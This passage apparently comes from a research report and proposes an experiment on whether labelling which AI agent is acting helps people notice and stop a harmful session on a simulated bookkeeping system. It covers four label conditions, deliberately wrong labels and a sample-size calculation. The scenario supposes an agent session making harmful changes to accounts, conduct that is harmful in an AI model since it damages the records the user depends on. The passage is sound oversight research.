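No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of showing people which agent is acting. The interface studies changed several things at once and mostly focused on whether an agent's work was correct, not which of several agents had done it. The programming study used only one agent. Lee proposes an experiment that would vary agents' identities separately from the engineering of the system, but the proposal concerns personas and roles more broadly.

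A direct test could use the bookkeeper's desktop. Participants with office experience would enter receipts on a practice system while four simulated sessions worked on the same accounts. In some runs, one session would make a harmful change. In others, every change would be legitimate, so participants who stopped everything at the first surprise would interrupt legitimate work.

The researchers would assign each participant at random to one of four displays:

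1. No label.
2. A neutral label of the same size, such as the time.
3. A number for each session, such as "Agent 3".
4. The session's name and job, such as "Records subagent, working for the invoice agent".

Everything else, including the stop button and activity log, would stay the same. Comparing the first two displays would show whether extra text distracts people. Comparing the second with the third and fourth would show whether identifying the agent helps, and whether a job description adds anything to a number. A few runs with a deliberately wrong label would test how readily people trust it.

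The main result would be the share of people who stopped the harmful session first. If 60% did so with the neutral label and 80% with the full name, the researchers would need about 80 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is several times the number of participants in any of the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.

They should also measure how long the harmful session kept running, how many harmless sessions people stopped, which changes people reversed, and how confident people were. Noticing the change and stopping the right session need separate scores, because a label might help people choose which session to stop without making them more likely to notice that something was wrong.
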